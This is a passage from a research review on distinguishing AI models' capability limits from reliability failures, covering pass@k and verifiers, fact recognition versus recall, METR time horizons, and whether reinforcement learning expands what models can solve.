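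A right answer from a leading model on a question whose answer is hard to guess is usually good evidence of sound reasoning, but a right answer from a small model after many attempts may not be. In the geometry study, some of the model's right answers probably came from partly sound reasoning that narrowed down the possibilities, and others from luck, so its coverage of 68.9 percent doesn't mean that it could solve that share of the problems.

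This makes pass@k weaker evidence of capability when the scorer checks only a short final answer. A large generation-verification gap may then reflect lucky guesses as well as a poor verifier. If the scorer checks the whole solution, as Lean does, a high pass@k is much stronger evidence of capability.

### Recognising facts and producing them

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) tested whether language models, like people, can recognise facts that they cannot recall. They trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease. The models learned to judge whether a stated answer was right before they could produce the right answer themselves. Later training on unrelated facts damaged their ability to produce answers much more than their ability to judge them.

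After the researchers trained the models on a changed version of a fact, the models gave the new answer but accepted both the new and the old answer as correct. Such a model is a poor verifier of facts that have changed.

Davidson and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, using share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 produced the right score 50 percent of the time. It accepted 80 percent of true scores and rejected 88 percent of false ones, an average of 84 percent. Guessing would average 50 percent on these yes-or-no questions but would almost never produce the right score. On a scale from 0 for guessing to 100 for perfect accuracy, the model reached 68 in checking and about 50 in producing, so the gap remains but shrinks from 34 points to about 18. More reasoning did not meaningfully improve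 either ability.

These results seem to conflict with the small gains that Lu and colleagues found on knowledge questions. Those gains were probably small because many of the questions were multiple-choice. Answering such a question only requires recognising the right option, so a separate check adds little.

If a model can recognise a fact that it fails to produce, the information is in its weights, and the failure is a control deficit as long as the system can generate the right candidate. With the basketball rates (t = 0.80, f = 0.12), having the model choose among its own answers could raise a 50 percent success rate to at most 87 percent. That figure assumes the model rejects its own mistakes as readily as it rejects false scores made up by someone else, and the evidence on self-checking makes this doubtful. Davidson and colleagues did not test such a system.

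### Which failures a verifier can expose

A verifier gives the clearest evidence of a control deficit when it can recognise a correct answer without solving the problem itself. Many rules about an answer's form can be checked this way, which is why retries with a checker were informative on IFEval++ and on prompts with many constraints. Sudoku solutions, formal proofs and well-tested programs can too. In the million-move Tower of Hanoi run, voting on each move served the same purpose without an answer key.

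A program that checks whether a row has 312 items has to count them, so a model's success with the program's help would not be evidence that the model itself can count. The same is true of arithmetic if the checker computes the sum.

For many other failures, no practical and reliable verifier exists. An ordinary program can't easily tell which mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and a second model may misread the picture in the same way. It is similarly hard to verify answers to legal questions or judge whether a text meets a vague request. If selecting among several answers doesn't improve results on such tasks, that therefore doesn't establish a capability limit.

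People can replace the verifier when there are few answers to read. For some problems in OpenAI's *first proof submissions*, human judges chose the best of a few attempts. This can show what a model can produce, but the reliability of the submitted answers then depends on both the model and the judges.

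## Larger models and further training

Some failures disappear when a developer releases a new model, without a verifier or any other added control. The new model may have gained an ability, or it may use an old one more reliably. Successive models usually differ in size, training data and training method. Size predicted IFEval++ scores poorly, although larger models did keep long running totals more reliably.

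### Time horizons at 50 and 80 percent

The best-known measure of progress across generations comes from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It rates a task's difficulty by how long a human expert takes to complete it. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which a fitted curve predicts it will succeed half the time, and its 80 percent horizon is the length at which the curve predicts 80 percent success. Neither horizon measures how long a model can work alone. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

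The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them, gives each model six runs per task, and fits a curve that we can write as:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the 50 percent horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting P to 0.8 gives an 80 percent horizon of h / 4^(1/β), so the ratio between the two horizons depends only on β.

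tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, gives METR's figures for two OpenAI models. GPT-5 had a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes, a ratio of 5.5. For the earlier o3, the horizons were 1 hour 32 minutes and 20 minutes, a ratio of 4.6. This difference is too small to mean much. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) puts the usual uncertainty in a horizon at about a factor of two in each direction.

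METR describes the trends in the 50 and 80 percent horizons across many models as "very similar", and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* infers that the ratio between the two horizons has stayed roughly constant. The 80 percent horizon therefore lags by a fairly steady amount of time. A ratio of 5.5 is about two and a half doublings, so at METR's long-run rate of one doubling every six to seven months, the 80 percent horizon takes 15 to 17 months to reach today's 50 percent horizon. At the faster recent rate that Metavert cites, one doubling in about 129 days, it takes ten months.

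It is harder to tell whether the ratio has changed in the newest models, because they are too capable for the test to measure well. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours (95 percent confidence interval, 5.3 to 66 hours), and METR warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. According to Metavert, METR's report on the later GPT-5.6 Sol gives no 80 percent horizon. In a November METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

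Even for older models, the ratio is a weak measure of consistency. A curve with two parameters can't fit the easy and hard tasks separately, so, as METR points out, better performance on very hard tasks can lower the estimated 80 percent horizon. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) fitted a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take 2 minutes. GPT-5's 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes lies in this range, where the curve is so flat that a small change in the success rate corresponds to a large change in the horizon. The ratio could therefore change as models' horizons move out of this range, even if the models were no more consistent.

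The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated both in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, while a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

Horizons also depend heavily on the kind of work. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software tasks, partly because of poor perception. The many visual errors in Humanity's First Exam are consistent with this. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's results with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own work. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times too long. Real work is messier than METR's self-contained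 tasks, so a model may fail at it for lack of context that an employee would have.

### Why parallel growth fits both explanations

The 80 percent horizon is a limited measure of reliability because, like any average score, it doesn't show whether a model fails some tasks every time or fails every task occasionally.

Better control can lengthen both horizons by the same factor. Suppose a model fails only because it makes fatal slips at a constant rate λ, so it completes a task of length t with probability e^(−λt). Its 50 percent horizon is then 0.693/λ and its 80 percent horizon is 0.223/λ. Halving the rate of slips doubles both horizons, and their ratio stays at 3.1.

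New abilities can produce the same pattern. Suppose another model either always solves a given task or never does, and tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. It can solve four fifths of the 25-minute tasks and half of the 137-minute tasks. If its successor can solve the same shares of tasks twice as long, its 80% and 50% time horizons are both double the first model's, and their ratio stays at 5.5.

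Running each task repeatedly can distinguish these cases. METR reports that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. Its pass@k was therefore about two thirds and its pass^k about one third, and each explanation applies to some of its failures.

The same breakdown for a series of models would be more informative than the two horizons. If the share of tasks never solved shrank from one model to the next, that would suggest new abilities, while a shift from "sometimes" to "always" solved would suggest better control. Six runs are rather few for this, because a model that seldom solves a task may well fail all six.

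This method cannot reliably measure the much higher success rates that matter most for control. Applying the formula to GPT-5's two horizons gives a 99 percent horizon of about half a minute. METR does not publish such figures, because estimating them would take around 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths. Nearly all of those tasks would also have to be free of faults, since if 2 percent were broken, every model's 99 percent horizon would be measured as zero.

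### Reinforcement learning as a test

Reinforcement learning allows a cleaner comparison because researchers can test the same model before and after training. Usually, for mathematics, the model writes several solutions to each training problem, a program checks the final answers, and training adjusts the weights to make the solutions that reached correct answers more likely.

As with a larger model, the original model's runs indicate what further training changed. If the original model already solved a newly mastered problem in some runs, its earlier failure was largely one of selection, whereas if it practically never did, the training added a capability.

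Yang Yue and colleagues introduced this use of pass@k curves in *Does reinforcement learning really incentivize reasoning capacity in LLMs beyond the base model?* (2025). They drew many answers from models before and after training and compared pass@k as k grew. Training often raised pass@1, but at large k the original models caught up with the trained ones and sometimes overtook them, according to summaries in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026).

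A made-up example shows how the curves can cross. Before training, a model solves 90 of 100 problems with probability 0.2 each and never solves the other ten. After training, it solves 80 problems with probability 0.9 each and never solves the other 20. Training raises its pass@1 from 18 to 72 percent but lowers its pass@64 from 90 to 80 percent, and the curves cross at about ten attempts. The trained model is far more useful to someone who asks once, but it can no longer solve ten problems that it used to solve occasionally.

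The training procedure itself favours this outcome. In a common method called GRPO, the model makes a group of attempts at a problem, and each attempt counts in the update according to its advantage:

A_i = (r_i − r̄) / σ

Here r_i is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, r̄ is the group's average, and σ is its standard deviation. A tiny constant added to σ prevents division by zero. If one of eight attempts is right, its advantage is +2.6 and that of each wrong attempt is −0.4, so the right solution becomes more likely. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. When the success rate is 1 percent, all eight attempts fail 92 percent of the time. Cai and colleagues point out that the problems a model most needs to learn from are the most likely to give no signal.

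### Answers the model could already sample

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, tested whether training had made new problems solvable. They found 29 school arithmetic problems from GSM8K that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before training, when it always chose the most probable token, but got right afterwards. When they sampled the original model 64 times on each problem, it solved all 29 at least once.

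The original model's pass@k on these problems was 23.5 percent at k = 1, 60 percent at 4, 91 percent at 16 and 100 percent at 64. A model that gives the right answer in nearly a quarter of its runs needs a way to settle on that answer more than it needs new knowledge. Most of these failures were control deficits, caused in part by taking only the most probable token. However, the sample had only 29 problems. If a tenth of all such problems had been beyond the original model, a sample of this size would have contained none of them about 5 percent of the time.

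Some of the measured gain reflected better formatting more than better arithmetic. In further experiments with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Du and colleagues gave each answer a strict score, which required the right answer inside a set of tags, and a lenient score, which ignored the tags. Short training raised the strict score much more than the lenient one.

The researchers then identified the features in the model's activations that training had strengthened, which mostly concerned formatting, such as breaks between steps. Adding these features to the activations of the original model, without training it, raised its use of the tags from 9 to 60 percent and its strict accuracy from 5.0 to 19.2 percent, compared with 17.5 percent for the trained model. Where the tags matter only for scoring, much of this improvement came from removing a measurement artefact.

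Training for another 2,000 steps did more, raising lenient accuracy from 30.0 to 40.8 percent. Du and colleagues call this a modest but genuine gain in reasoning. It could equally be a gain in reliability, because single-run accuracy doesn't show whether the earlier model could have solved the additional problems on other runs.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book about training on one or a few graphics processors, has a chapter titled "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand". Cai and colleagues' results for ordinary reinforcement learning are less uniform. They trained five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested them on MATH500 and two sets of 30 competition problems, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. On average, pass@256 fell by half a point, but the same recipe narrowed the range of problems some models could solve and widened it for others. On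 MATH500, Llama 3.1 8B's pass@256 fell from 73.6 to 55.4 percent even as its pass@1 rose from 9.2 to 12.4 percent, while Qwen3-8B's pass@1 rose from 20.3 to 46.2 percent and its pass@256 from 91.7 to 96.4 percent.

### Gains that remain at large k

#### Training with a search tool

Zhai and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning does add capability when a model has to use tools. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 problems to answer questions with a search tool. The critical test had 100 "bridge" questions, such as one asking the nationality of a certain film's director. The model must find the director's name before it can search for that person.

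On these questions, the curves crossed in the opposite direction from those of Yang Yue and colleagues. The original model was slightly ahead at k = 1, 36.3 percent to 33.5 percent, but the trained model led at k = 64, 81 percent to 77 percent. Zhai and colleagues conclude that training made the model a little less reliable but enabled it to solve problems that the original model could not solve with any number of attempts.

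The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The trained model gained five problems and lost one. If training had changed nothing, each of these six would have been equally likely to be gained or lost, and a split at least this favourable would occur 11 percent of the time. On mathematics problems without the tool, the trained model gained three problems and lost three, so some change by chance is normal. A model with a 2 percent chance of solving a problem on each run would also fail all 64 attempts on about a quarter of such problems.

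A simpler explanation for a curve that starts lower and ends higher is that training may have made the model's attempts more varied, much as a higher temperature would. The trained model produced an average of 45.5 distinct search sequences per question, compared with 40.1 for the original model. Running the original model at several temperatures would show whether it could match the trained model's pass@64, a test that Zhai and colleagues list as future work. They also describe training as shifting probability among strategies the original model already had, which is close to what the selection account predicts.

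Zhai and colleagues found more convincing evidence when they trained a third copy of the model to imitate expert solutions to the same 200 problems. This copy solved only 73 of the bridge questions with 64 attempts at each, and its searches became much more alike, with 14.7 distinct sequences per question. The model trained by reinforcement learning solved nine questions that this copy never solved, and the copy solved one that the other model never did. A split that uneven would rarely happen by chance. The training method therefore affects how many problems a model can still solve, even when the training problems are the same.

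#### A curriculum with a teacher

Cai and colleagues obtained larger gains by giving the model help on problems that ordinary reinforcement learning can't use. They repeated the following steps three times:

1. Sample the model up to 256 times on each training problem and record how many attempts it takes to get a right answer.
2. Choose ten problems that it solves only after more than 32 attempts and ten that it doesn't solve in 256, and train it on a teacher's worked solutions to them.
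3. Run reinforcement learning on a range of problems that includes hard ones but still produces enough right answers to learn from.

The table shows the change in pass@256, in percentage points, averaged over the three tests.

| Model | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Curriculum with teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +1.2 | +8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −5.0 | +11.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | +14.2 | +17.0 |
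| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | −14.9 | +7.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | +2.0 | +5.8 |
| Average | −0.5 | +9.8 |

Across all five models, the original versions left 538 problems unsolved after 256 attempts. After the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these but no longer solved 38 others that they had solved before. Chance would produce about as many changes in each direction, so the gain is real. Its exact size is less certain, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct accounts for 86 of the 538 problems, while its pass@256 scores imply only 53.

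These results show that a little help from a teacher's worked solutions can make many more problems solvable. For problems that the original models almost never solved, this is what we would expect if the failures were capability limits that further training can remove. Because the models had this help, the results don't show that rewards alone can teach a model something new.

The original DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B solved only 15.2 percent of MATH500 on a single attempt and none of AIME 2024, which is surprisingly low for a model built for long mathematical reasoning. A tight length limit or a strict answer format may have kept it from getting credit for many problems it could solve. If so, training that taught it to finish within the limit would also raise pass@256. Rescoring the original outputs and rerunning the unfinished ones with a higher limit would test this.

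### How much a large k can show

The choice of k, the number of attempts allowed per problem, partly decides the result. Suppose training raises a problem's success rate from 0.2 percent to 50 percent. The untrained model would probably fail all of 64 attempts, making the gain look like a new capability, but it would almost certainly succeed at least once in 3,000, making the gain look like better selection. As with the line between "cannot" and "rarely", which test is fairer depends on how easily someone can recognise a right answer.

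An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 uniform random guesses would include the right one 23 percent of the time. Four of the ten AIME scores for Cai and colleagues' original models are lower, between 10 and 20 percent. Scores this low don't show that the models solved any problem by reasoning, and they suggest that many runs produced no usable answer or repeated the same wrong one.

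Guessing can also hide what training adds. If the original model reaches some right answers by faulty reasoning and the trained model reaches them by sound reasoning, their pass@k may be equal at large k even though only the trained model can solve the problems. Cai and colleagues cite research by Xumeng Wen and colleagues that takes the reasoning into account when scoring, and its results are more favourable to reinforcement learning.

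Contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data, can also distort the comparison. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) lists it among the weaknesses of reasoning benchmarks. GSM8K and the MATH problems behind MATH500 have been public since 2021. A model that saw a solution in its first stage of training may reproduce it in one of 64 attempts, and reinforcement learning would then only make it do so more often. Du and colleagues mention studies in which even spurious rewards raised accuracy, which is hard to explain if training was teaching mathematics. Freshly generated problems, like the hidden formulas that Koplow and colleagues used, would be a better test.

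It is also unclear how far these findings apply to the leading models. The experiments used models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and some training runs were very short. Leading developers train much larger models for longer, and outsiders usually can't sample the versions from before reinforcement learning. Cai and colleagues cite one study in which prolonged, carefully controlled reinforcement learning enabled a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

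Such gains can also come from better reliability at each step, which can turn a problem a model almost never solves into one it often solves, as in the five-step example from Wang, Li and colleagues. This improvement would count as a new capability in a comparison of pass@k on whole solutions.
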